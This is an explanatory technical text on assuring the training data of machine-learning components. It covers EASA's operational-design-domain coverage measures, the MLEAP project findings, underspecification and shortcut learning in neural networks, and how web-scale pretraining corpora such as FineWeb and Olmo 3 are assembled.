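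Review does not catch every omission. Paterson and colleagues describe another application of AMLAS, to a system that helps pathologists diagnose prostate cancer. During deployment, the team discovered that the system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This hazard was missing from the original analysis, which the team had to reopen. Paterson and colleagues say that how to justify the four data criteria from a safety perspective is still an open question.

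## How is coverage of an operating domain measured, and what does it show?

The team in the stop-sign example had to show that its images included every viable combination of six features of the driving environment. To check a claim like that, engineers need to list the relevant conditions and compare the data with the list. They take the list from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions that a component is designed for.

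A dataset is complete if it contains examples of every condition named in the requirements. It is representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they do in operation, or if the team can justify the difference. Coverage measures completeness as the share of the listed conditions, or of their combinations, that the data contain.

### Turning a domain into parameters

The car industry introduced the operational design domain (ODD), and aviation engineers have since adapted it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, describes a domain as a list of parameters, each with a range of allowed values and, where it matters, a record of how often each value occurs. Some parameters describe the environment, such as air temperature and wind. Others describe the aircraft's state, such as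 altitude and pitch, or its health, such as whether the component must keep working after a sensor fails.

Engineers first define the domain for the whole system, then allocate part of it to the component that contains the model, and part of that to the model itself. Kaakai and colleagues illustrate this with a flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. In their example, a learned component works only during take-off. Its domain covers speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (0.4 times the local speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it.

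The developers in the example have too little take-off data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The component must still handle airports below sea level, so another function has to take over there. The upper speed limit may also be wrong, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the team didn't mean to exclude these aircraft, a requirement is missing, and the team will find out when a cargo aircraft uses the system.

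Kaakai and colleagues then sort the data that a model can meet in operation by its position relative to the domain.

| Category | Meaning | Take-off example, for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, with correct values | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at the limit of its range | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits together | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
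| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination that cannot occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside the domain because of an error in processing | The same outlier, with 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the domain as written, but would be outside it if the list of parameters were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

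A simple range check catches outliers. Inliers and novelties are harder to catch because their values look normal. Engineers can catch some inliers by comparing a reading with one from an independent sensor.

### What EASA asks for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance that anticipates later rules, and it applies only to models that assist people or work in a team with them and that stop learning before approval.

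Under its objectives, an applicant should define the parameters of the component's ODD and trace them to those of the whole system (DA-03). The applicant should also write data quality requirements, including ones for completeness and representativeness (DA-04), collect data in accordance with the ODD (DM-01), and verify that the data meet the requirements (DM-07).

To measure completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each parameter into steps, which cuts the domain into boxes, and counting the examples in each box. In the take-off example, steps of 0.05 Mach and 1,000 feet would divide the model's domain into 120 boxes, few enough for a team to look at each one. Adding air temperature and take-off weight, with ten steps each, would increase the number to 12,000.

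Measured coverage depends heavily on the size of the steps each parameter is divided into. If a team uses only one step per parameter, the domain is a single box and one example fills it. EASA says the number of steps should be based on the granularity each parameter requires, which leaves the decision to the applicant's experts.

To be representative, the data should be sampled independently from the right distribution. For a parameter such as altitude or time of day, a team can check this with a standard statistical test. A chi-square test, for example, compares the number of examples in each altitude band with the number expected from operational records. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can list every possible background.

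For images, it describes a program that takes a dataset and returns the probability that the data came from the operating domain. The program needs no labels, which saves work. But to check the program, the team needs data that it already knows to be typical of the domain, and it may have none for a new kind of operation.

### Counting the combinations

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of features. In the stop-sign example, three of the six features have four levels and three have three, which gives the 1,728 combinations counted earlier (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). The requirement covers only the viable combinations, so it presumably leaves out cases such as glare from a low sun in the dark.

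If the team wanted every combination for each of the 43 classes of sign, it would have 74,304 cells to fill with about 52,000 images. Even if it could choose the content of each image, at least 30% of the cells would be empty. If each image were equally likely to fall into any cell, about half the cells would be empty. Real photographs cluster in ordinary weather, so the actual share of empty cells would be higher.

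The average class has about 1,209 images, enough to fill every viable cell only if at least 519 of the combinations are impossible and no two images share a cell.

The hazard in the example concerned only stop signs, so a team could reasonably ask for full coverage of that class alone. Ten examples in each of the 1,728 cells would still require 17,280 stop sign images, a third of the size of the whole dataset.

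Software testers face the same rapid growth in combinations when a program has many settings. They often use pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different settings to appear together in at least one test. The six features form 15 pairs of features. Three of these join two four-level features and have 16 value pairs each. Nine join a four-level feature to a three-level one and have 12 each, and three join two three-level features and have 9 each. The total is 48 + 108 + 27 = 183 value pairs. Each image contains 15 of them, and 25 well-chosen images can cover all 183.

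Those 25 images would contain at most 1.4% of the full combinations and miss at least 347 of the 847 possible combinations of three values. A dataset could therefore include heavy rain at night, a half-hidden sign in heavy rain and a half-hidden sign at night, but no image of a half-hidden sign in heavy rain at night.

Testers accept this because they expect most faults in a conventional program to show up with one or two particular settings. That expectation is weaker for an image detector. Rain, darkness and branches each make a sign harder to see, so a network might cope with any two of them and fail when all three occur. Also, running a program on a pair of settings gives a tester evidence of how the program handles that pair, but adding an image that combines two conditions to the training data doesn't show a team how the network will handle them.

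Pairwise coverage is still useful as a minimum, because a missing pair is a clear defect that a simple query will find. Beyond that, it makes sense to require full coverage of the combinations that the hazard analysis marks as dangerous.

### The price of rare conditions

Filling a cell takes a lot of data when the condition is rare. Suppose a condition appears in one in 100,000 video frames. The chance that n independent frames all miss it is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. The team therefore needs about 300,000 independent frames for a 95% chance of at least one example, and ten million to expect a hundred.

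Requiring the frames to be independent greatly increases the driving needed. At ten frames per second, 300,000 frames take just over eight hours to record, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If the scene changes enough to count as new only every ten seconds, the team needs about 830 hours.

A condition that is rare in a dataset can still occur often in service. The stop-sign car's camera produces 1.2 million frames in 1,000 miles, and about 12 of them would show the condition. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would record about 120,000 such frames a year.

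Independence also matters when the team divides its data. For safety-related uses, EASA says that the test data should have no data point in common with the training and validation data. A team could comply with the letter of this rule by putting one frame of a video in the training set and the next in the test set. The model could then pass a test on a scene it had already learned.

### Why completeness and representativeness pull apart

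A representative dataset of 52,000 images would probably contain no example of a condition that occurs once in 100,000 frames. Adding a hundred staged or synthetic examples makes the dataset more complete but less representative, because the condition is then almost 200 times as common in the data as on the road.

In *MLEAP*, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues consider this trade-off unavoidable because a model can learn rare cases correctly only if developers amplify them. MLEAP was a two-year, EU-funded project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives.

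The trade-off also affects how engineers should read test results. If a detector misses 1% of signs in ordinary conditions and 50% in a condition that makes up 0.1% of driving, a representative test set gives a miss rate of 1.05%, which hides the weakness. A test set with equal numbers from both conditions gives 25.5%, which badly overstates how often the car will miss a sign. EASA wants attention to both completeness and representativeness in the training, validation and test sets, so making one set complete and another representative isn't enough. It is better to report results for each condition separately and then weight them by how often the condition occurs.

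For that, the team needs to know how often it occurs. Belkacem and colleagues see this as the basic difficulty with both properties, because nobody can estimate either objectively without knowing everything the component will meet and how often.

Representativeness matters because statistical guarantees depend on it. EASA asks applicants for a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between a model's error in development and its error in operation. The bound holds with a stated probability, and only if the training data are a fair sample of the operating domain. One version in the concept paper limits the gap to √((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N), where N is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of the model family's complexity.

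If the team trains a model from a fairly simple family with d = 1,000 on all 52,000 images and accepts a 5% chance of failure, the formula allows a gap of up to 30 percentage points. Reducing that limit to one point would take over 120 million images. Neural networks are usually far more complex, and EASA concedes that the bounds for large models are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data. MLEAP obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive ones for deep networks.

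A team can get a much tighter bound from test data, because a test-set bound does not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,400 test images, a fifth of the dataset, the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies to the average error over the distribution the test images came from, which in the stop-sign example is German roads. It is also of little use for the condition that makes up 0.1% of driving, since only about ten of the test images would show it.

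### What happened when MLEAP tried the methods

Counting boxes works for altitude and speed, but images and speech need other methods. In slides from a meeting with the aviation industry, EASA (2024) reported that the MLEAP project had found more than 80 methods that might help assess completeness or representativeness. The project selected about 20 for testing, first on small public datasets and then, for those that passed, on aviation tasks.

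One task was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its data come from lookup tables that list the right manoeuvre for every combination of inputs on a grid, so the dataset is complete by construction. The researchers plotted the data using principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to two or three that can be plotted. They expected a complete and representative dataset to fill the plot evenly, but found regular patterns and a strong imbalance towards the sharper manoeuvres, and asked whether the data were representative or even learnable. The example shows that a complete dataset need not be representative, because a table that lists every encounter once doesn't record how often drones meet each one.

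Another task was to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. The researchers enlarged the dataset through augmentation, a common remedy for missing data that adds altered copies of existing images. The points on the plot became denser, which they read as better completeness, but covered a smaller area, which they read as worse representativeness. They also looked at which parts of the trained network responded to the images. They saw no difference in the trends between the original and the augmented data, and concluded that the model was not learning from the added images.

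The lightning images show that a quality check can miss a lack of coverage. The project ran Cleanlab, an open-source tool that looks for wrong labels, near-duplicates, blurred images and similar faults. It found few problems with the lightning images: one had an odd size, two were near-duplicates, and none was blurred. But there were only 28 lightning images for training, compared with 3,659 images of dents, and only three for testing.

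The target was to detect damage correctly more than 95% of the time. If the model found the damage in all three test images, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 95% detection, the team would need at least 59 test images with no misses.

Speech gave the poorest results. The researchers wanted to compare air traffic control utterances by meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model produces to represent each recording. They tried four kinds of embedding, and none captured meaning.

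Graph-based analysis was more promising for data with few variables. It searches systematically for combinations of values with too few examples, much as a team would search the 1,728 combinations for stop signs. The result depends on how many examples the user sets as enough.

Belkacem and colleagues conclude that almost no tools exist specifically for completeness or representativeness. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, including the required level of performance and how people label the data, but no method they tested could isolate even some of them. Experts had to interpret the results of every method. The researchers still regard the results as encouraging, and the methods did point experts to places worth examining. None of these methods gives a pass mark, so an assessor should treat the output as a reason to look at part of a dataset.

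EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's full report, describes another way to relate new inputs to old ones, based on an analysis of 109 classification datasets. The convex hull of a dataset is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all its points. The hypothesis is that a model interpolates between known examples for inputs inside the hull and extrapolates for inputs outside it. With two variables, such as altitude and speed, it is easy to check whether an input is inside the hull, though the hull can enclose a large region with no data. The hull is much less useful for raw images, where each pixel is a dimension and almost any new photograph will fall outside the hull of the old ones.

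### The list of conditions is an assumption

All these measures depend on the choice of parameters, which is why the take-off example has a novelty category. The engineers described the domain only by altitude and Mach number, and either ignored air temperature or assumed that it would stay as it was when they collected the data. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model receives Mach 0.225 instead of Mach 0.3, and responds as it would to an ordinary flight at the lower value. The mechanism is real, but the figures are only illustrative, since a change that large would require air at nearly 200 °C.

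Even if every box in the two-parameter domain were full of examples, the model could still respond wrongly. Kaakai and colleagues note that a monitor may be unable to detect novelty data during operation, because if engineers knew which feature to watch, they would already have made it a parameter. The system can sometimes detect that the model's output is out of range. Otherwise, engineers have to rely on identifying the parameters thoroughly during development.

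The stop-sign features have similar gaps. Distance is not among the six, although the safety requirement applies to signs up to 80 metres away and a distant sign occupies few pixels. A team could cover all 1,728 combinations with signs photographed from ten metres. It could also cover them using only German roads, so the example needs separate requirements on the country and the camera. In the SMIRK project, nobody had listed a pedestrian's occupation among the conditions the development data must cover, and the construction worker caused most of the new misses.

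EASA asks subject-matter experts to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. It also expects teams to refine the ODD repeatedly during training, and suggests that they could stop once the model reaches its required performance. This is sensible as long as somebody checks the refined ODD against the aircraft's mission. A team that keeps narrowing the ranges until the model passes will accurately describe where the model works, but the rest of the system must handle everything the team excluded.

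Kaakai and colleagues noted in 2023 that aviation standards had no process for verifying coverage of a component's operational design domain (ODD). They expected engineers to find missing parameters during testing, during ODD validation, or from data gathered in service, and then to add the parameter or widen a range.

Data from service are a valuable check because nobody chose the conditions in advance, but they have gaps. An aircraft or car records only the places and weather in which its operator already uses it. A violent crash can also destroy a recorder or cut its power, so the worst accidents may be the least well recorded. A team that derives its operating conditions from such logs could have detailed data on minor incidents and very little on the accidents that its safety requirements are meant to prevent.

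## Does a dataset that meets its requirements fix what the component learns?

Even if the stop-sign team's dataset fully met all five requirements, the team would still need to know whether those images determine how the trained detector behaves. If data can determine the behavior of any component, they should do so for a detector with one task and a written list of operating conditions.

### Thirty-two rules for one set of photographs

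In realistic images of German road signs, only one class of sign is octagonal and bears the word STOP. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted decision rules from neural networks, points out that such images cannot separate the shape from the word.

Suppose we describe whatever the camera sees by three yes-or-no features: an octagonal outline, the word STOP, and red colouring. These can combine in eight ways, but the photographs show only the three ordinary combinations.

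| What the camera sees | Octagon | STOP | Red | Stop sign? | In the photographs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Speed limit | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Blue direction sign | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Stop sign under snow | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Stop sign with a sticker over the word | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Stop sign bleached by the sun | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
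| Red advertising board with the word STOP | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Black-and-white poster with the word STOP | no | yes | no | no | no |

A detection rule has to give an answer in all eight cases. The photographs determine the answer in three cases and leave the other five open, so 2⁵ = 32 rules agree with every photograph. All 32 also agree with every test image from the same roads. Only one of them, "it is a stop sign if it is an octagon", is right in all eight cases. The rule "it is a stop sign if it bears the word STOP" is wrong in four of the five unseen cases. A car that used it would drive past a snow-covered sign and brake for an advertising board, which are the hazards behind SR1 and SR2.

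Fifty million more photographs of ordinary signs would still leave 32 rules that fit the data, but one labelled photograph of a snow-covered sign would cut the number to 16. Real images have far more than three features. Twenty yes-or-no features give over a million combinations, and a dataset that lacked only 100 of them would leave 2¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 10³⁰.

*Attack logics, not outputs* avoids the problem with 7,227 synthetic images that freely mix shapes, colours and symbols, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. The stop-sign team could not use these images, because its requirement DR2 allows only signs found on UK roads. The team wrote DR2 to keep the data relevant, but it would exclude the images that best separate outline from wording.

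### What changes with the random seed

Training produces one of the rules that fit the data, and which one depends partly on chance. A network usually starts from random weights, which the software generates from a number called the random seed. The seed also sets the order in which the network sees the examples.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), is the best-known study of this effect. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the training source that the developers kept back for testing. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on data from other sources.

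Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two parameters, β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits these counts as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, because both give a rate of 0.2 per day. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second.

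D'Amour and colleagues generated the case counts from the model itself, so a wrong equation can't be the cause of the problem. The pair that training returned depended on the starting value of D. Epidemiologists solve the problem with evidence other than case counts, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

The group then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary images, on images that software had corrupted as strongly as the benchmark allows, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

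| Test images | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The 50 models' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated images follow a normal curve, the best model would be roughly ten points ahead of the worst. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a model's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, so picking the model with the best ordinary score would not have helped a developer find the most accurate one on pixelated images.

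However, pixelation lowered the average model's accuracy by 56 points, a loss that no choice of seed would have recovered. The experiment supports the narrower claim that an ordinary test cannot identify the more robust of two models. Much more training data did not remove the effect. A larger network, first trained on 300 million images, reached 86.2% on ordinary images, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but its standard deviation on images with changed contrast was 1.9 points.

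A medical experiment in the same paper is closer to the stop-sign case. The group trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies whose stated probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four familiar cameras were clearly different on the fifth. There were only 287 images from the new camera, but chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). The BSI team's argument for accepting a different camera under DR1 concerns only the camera, but the experiment suggests that the outcome also depends on which copy of the model the team has.

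Researchers still find the effect in newer medical models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that equally accurate models give conflicting predictions for the same patients. The conflicts become rarer when developers use a larger and more accurate model, or when they combine several models and have the system abstain when the models disagree. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulation to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence developers need to claim that one model is better than another.

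### Shortcuts that every copy learns

Comparing copies trained with different seeds reveals only the behaviour on which they differ. Some unwanted rules are so easy to learn that nearly every copy adopts them, so the comparison can miss them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls these shortcuts, meaning decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

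Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and it learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes around. They also describe a real case in which a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

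Such rules persist in recent networks. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists ImageNet classes for which networks of several designs still assign the label to the background after the researchers cover the object. Military uniforms, for example, seem to trigger the label "bearskin", the tall fur hat. One weakness of the method is that the covering patch itself may change the network's answer, as it seemed to in one image of a spider.

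*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) gives a condition that a team can check in its data. Shortcuts arise when the factors that matter to the task, u, and those that don't, v, are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u) p(v). A team could make independence a dataset requirement, for example that the share of images with a painted stop line shall be the same for every class of sign. Meeting it would take many unnatural photographs, since stop lines and stop signs normally appear together on real roads.

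The check also works only for factors that someone has listed, and some are invisible. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in pixels. They recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 different settings and tied each class to one setting, more or less strictly. Networks trained with stricter links relied more on compression to recognise objects, and those trained with strong links did worse on the original test images. They did better on test images with the same link, so the shortcut would have raised their scores on an ordinary held-out test. Weaker links already exist in widely used collections. Photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

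This matters for DR5, which the BSI team met partly with synthetic images. Hawkins has the team make rain and glare with generative AI and check a random sample for relevance and accuracy. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to pixel traces partly explains why some networks are good at telling generated images from real ones. If the team adds generated rain to some classes more than others, the detector could use the generator's traces to predict the class, and a person checking a sample would probably not notice.

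### Labels, architecture, training choices and starting weights

Labels can be correct without fully specifying what a component should learn. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a car that learns to recognise pedestrians and red lights from examples of when to stop, under the rule that it must stop for either. The network could classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop correctly every time. If a new rule then let the car proceed in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the car would mistake a person for a red light and drive on. In the BSI example, SR1 concerns stop signs on the car's planned path, but DR3 requires a box round every sign, whichever road it governs. The labels don't show which signs apply to the car, so other software has to work that out.

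The architecture excludes some rules before training starts. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture. The BSI example describes a function that draws boxes and then passes the contents of each box to a classifier, so the surroundings would not affect the classification. But the model Hawkins chooses, YOLO ("you only look once"), finds and classifies objects in a single pass over the whole image, so stop lines and junctions can influence the result.

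Training choices can determine how a component handles cases that the dataset leaves open. Stojnić and colleagues greatly reduced their networks' sensitivity to camera traces by randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale during training. In the three-feature example, greyscale conversion would turn ordinary stop signs into examples of bleached stop signs and halve the number of rules that fit the data. The dataset requirements would stay the same, so a reviewer who read only those would not know about the conversion.

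The starting weights deserve the most attention. Hawkins accepts the weights that the BSI team reuses from the autonomous truck because the driving scenes have similar enough features for both vehicles, so training should be faster "without compromising the ML safety requirements". DR1 to DR5 do not apply to the truck's images, and the example includes no details of where the truck drove, its camera or who labelled the images.

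Later training may not erase this history. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, on the same text, then trained each copy further 20 separate times on a task such as judging whether two sentences are similar. The resulting models scored almost equally on the task but varied widely in how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The strength of the association depended on the random seed of the original training as well as that of the later training. The language task is very different from finding signs, so the result shows only that inherited behaviour can survive later training. Stojnić and colleagues also found camera sensitivity in many widely used pretrained image networks.

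Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, treat reused models as an open problem for certification, partly because transferred weights can make a model worse and there is no good measure of how well they transfer. A better argument for the truck weights would include the requirements and records for the truck's data, and would compare the detector with others that the team trained from different starting points. If all of them passed the same tests on unfamiliar cameras and altered signs, there would be at least some evidence for the claim of similarity.

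### The missing check for unintended functions

Structural coverage analysis, the search for code that no test has run, can expose an unwanted function because the function has its own lines of code. Suppose a programmer left a maintenance routine in the ground-spoiler software that opens the panels when a test switch is on. No requirement mentions the switch, so no test turns it on, and the analysis lists the routine's lines as never run. Somebody then has to add the missing requirement or test, or delete the routine.

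Researchers have tried measuring test coverage by counting neurons, the units of a network, instead of lines of code. Luettig and colleagues report that this does not cover behaviour in the same way, partly because the same neurons take part in many responses. An advertising board can activate the neurons that a stop sign activates, so a test suite could exercise every neuron without revealing that the detector responds to boards.

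Searching the dataset for images that trace to no requirement does not help either, because a network can learn an unintended function without them. All 32 rules in the example come from the same three kinds of photograph, each of which traces fully to a requirement. The unwanted behaviour occurs on inputs that the dataset does not contain.

ISO/PAS 8800 calls for evidence that gives confidence in the absence of unintended functionality. The Overarching Properties, a set of principles developed with NASA and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, include "innocuity", which Luettig and colleagues explain as the requirement that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact. Engineers can't check a network for this part by part, but they can look for inputs that are inside the operating domain but unlike the training data, and observe how the network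 responds. A person still has to decide which responses are unwanted.

### What independent evidence adds

Defenders of the approach rely on independent verification data as well as the training data. Hawkins asks the people who build the verification data to add images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations that human drivers or earlier automated systems found hard, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light.

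If an independent team photographed ordinary signs on the same roads, all 32 rules would still pass, so the verifiers also need pictures on which the rules give different answers. D'Amour and colleagues describe one way to make them, called contrastive evaluation, in which testers change one thing in an input and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, testers could paint out the lettering on a stop sign or put the word STOP on a board.

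*TrafficSignBench* (2026) tested whether a simulated driving model used traffic signs by leaving the physical signs in the scene but removing the information about what each sign was. Over 580 pairs of runs, compliance with the signs fell from 90.3% to 28.9%, so the model was using them. At one crosswalk sign, compliance stayed at 100% because road markings and visible pedestrians gave the same cue, so the model's perfect score there is no evidence that it uses the sign.

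The generalisation bounds that EASA asks for are often too loose for large networks, as a simpler formula shows. If training could return any of M models, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate of every one of them exceeds its error rate on N independent training images by at most √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)). A network with one million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. With 52,000 images and δ at 5%, the bound on the gap is about 1,460 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the bound to one point would take about 110 billion images. Luettig and colleagues warn that theoretical bounds based on model complexity can mislead.

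The bound of about 1.2 points from the 10,400 test images holds for a single model, but the BSI team compares many candidates on its test data. With M = 100 candidates and N = 10,400 test images, the same formula gives a bound of 1.9 points. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn that developers must control such comparisons carefully or lose the guarantee. Even a tight bound would not identify the right rule, because all 32 rules have the same error rate on ordinary roads.

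Robustness checks measure how much of a known disturbance a model can tolerate. Hawkins uses the DeepCert method to add artificial haze to images, and the chosen model keeps its average precision above 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. This is evidence about fog, if artificial haze resembles it, but not about stickers or advertising boards. For some networks, formal verification can prove such limits instead of estimating them from samples, but the computation grows quickly with the network's size.

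The last layer of protection works while the system is running. Bloomfield and colleagues' templates surround a learned component with guards on its environment, its health and its behaviour. Cima and colleagues consider any performance guarantee to require a check that inputs resemble the development data. Such a monitor might reject a sign under heavy snow, but it would probably accept an advertising board, which is an ordinary part of a street scene. A monitor can also reject too much, as SMIRK's did with the construction worker. Hawkins mentions that a system could use the car's GPS position to estimate how likely a stop sign is. That seems a better safeguard against shortcuts, because a map does not share the camera's errors, though it will miss temporary signs. A second network trained on the same photographs would be weaker protection, since it could easily learn the same shortcut.

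### What data can carry for a bounded function

For a narrow component, a dataset can rule out every behaviour that contradicts an example, and it can support an estimate of average performance under the conditions in which the data were collected. It determines the whole function only if engineers can list nearly all the inputs, as with the lookup tables for drone collision avoidance, where only the values between grid points are left unspecified. For a component that recognises stop signs in camera images, the most useful dataset requirements state that, for each feature that usually accompanies a stop sign, the data shall include stop signs without that feature and other objects with it.

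A dataset can leave cases uncovered even when the inputs are much simpler than images. Luettig and colleagues built ADIMA, which identifies an LED connected to an aircraft computer from its voltage-current curve. Laboratory measurements describe the accepted LEDs well, but no laboratory can measure every other device that someone might connect by mistake. If the system mistakes one of those devices for an LED and powers it, it could start a fire. The designers therefore added a second network that rejects any curve too different from the ones it has learned to reproduce. According to their safety assessment, emergency lighting also needs further protection in the system's architecture.

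## What is known about the contents of web-scale pretraining corpora?

The stop-sign detector learns from images that a team gathered for one purpose. Developers train a large general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, for no single task, and others adapt it to many. The model first learns from a pretraining corpus, an enormous body of text taken mostly from the web, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in each document. Developers then train it further on smaller datasets built to shape how it behaves, but most of what it has learned about language and the world comes from the corpus.

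Most developers keep their corpora private. A few publish both the data and the code that produced them, so readers can follow in detail how people make these corpora.

### How developers build a corpus

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been publishing snapshots of the public web since 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how a team at the company Hugging Face turned 96 of these snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English text:

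1. They extracted the text from the raw web pages. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version, but it contained too many menus and too much boilerplate.
2. They removed adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses, kept the pages that a language classifier scored as English, and discarded pages that failed simple rules about quality and repetition. This left about 36 trillion tokens.
3. They removed duplicates. A program compared short runs of words across pages, grouped pages that were at least about 75% similar, and kept one page from each group at random. The team did this separately within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens.
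4. They applied more rules, for example dropping pages on which no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation. This left 15 trillion tokens.
5. They anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses.

FineWeb has kept growing since then. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that it contains more than 18.5 trillion tokens.

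A model's training mix usually combines web text with other sources, such as books, research papers, code and encyclopedias. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of the training mix for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, and filtering and deduplication left 9.7 billion, or about 4%. They combined these with five other sources to make a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens.

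| Source | Tokens in the cleaned pool | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Research papers with their LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
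| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Some sources have more tokens in the training mix than in the pool because the developers repeated them. They trained the model on each token of code about three times on average, and left out about two thirds of the web documents in the pool.

After this stage, the team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, meaning written by a program or another language model. For example, the team generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 practice problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. One useful dataset of rewritten mathematics had licence restrictions because its makers had used Meta's Llama models to write it, so the team produced its own version with a different model.

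### What the filters are chosen to improve

Penedo and colleagues chose nearly every step by experiment. For each option, they trained small models that differed only in their training data, then compared the models' average scores on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), mostly about common sense and school subjects. They trained more than 70 models this way.

FineWeb's treatment of duplicates shows how far this method can depart from what people would decide by reasoning alone. FineWeb first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, which cut the data to 4 trillion tokens but hardly improved the scores. To find out why, the paper compares two models, one trained on the 10% of text that survived from a 2013 snapshot and the other on text that had been removed from it. The model trained on the removed text did better. Good pages tend to reappear in many snapshots, so the pages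 left in an old snapshot were disproportionately advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted text. FineWeb went back to removing duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that appears in many snapshots can appear in the dataset many times.

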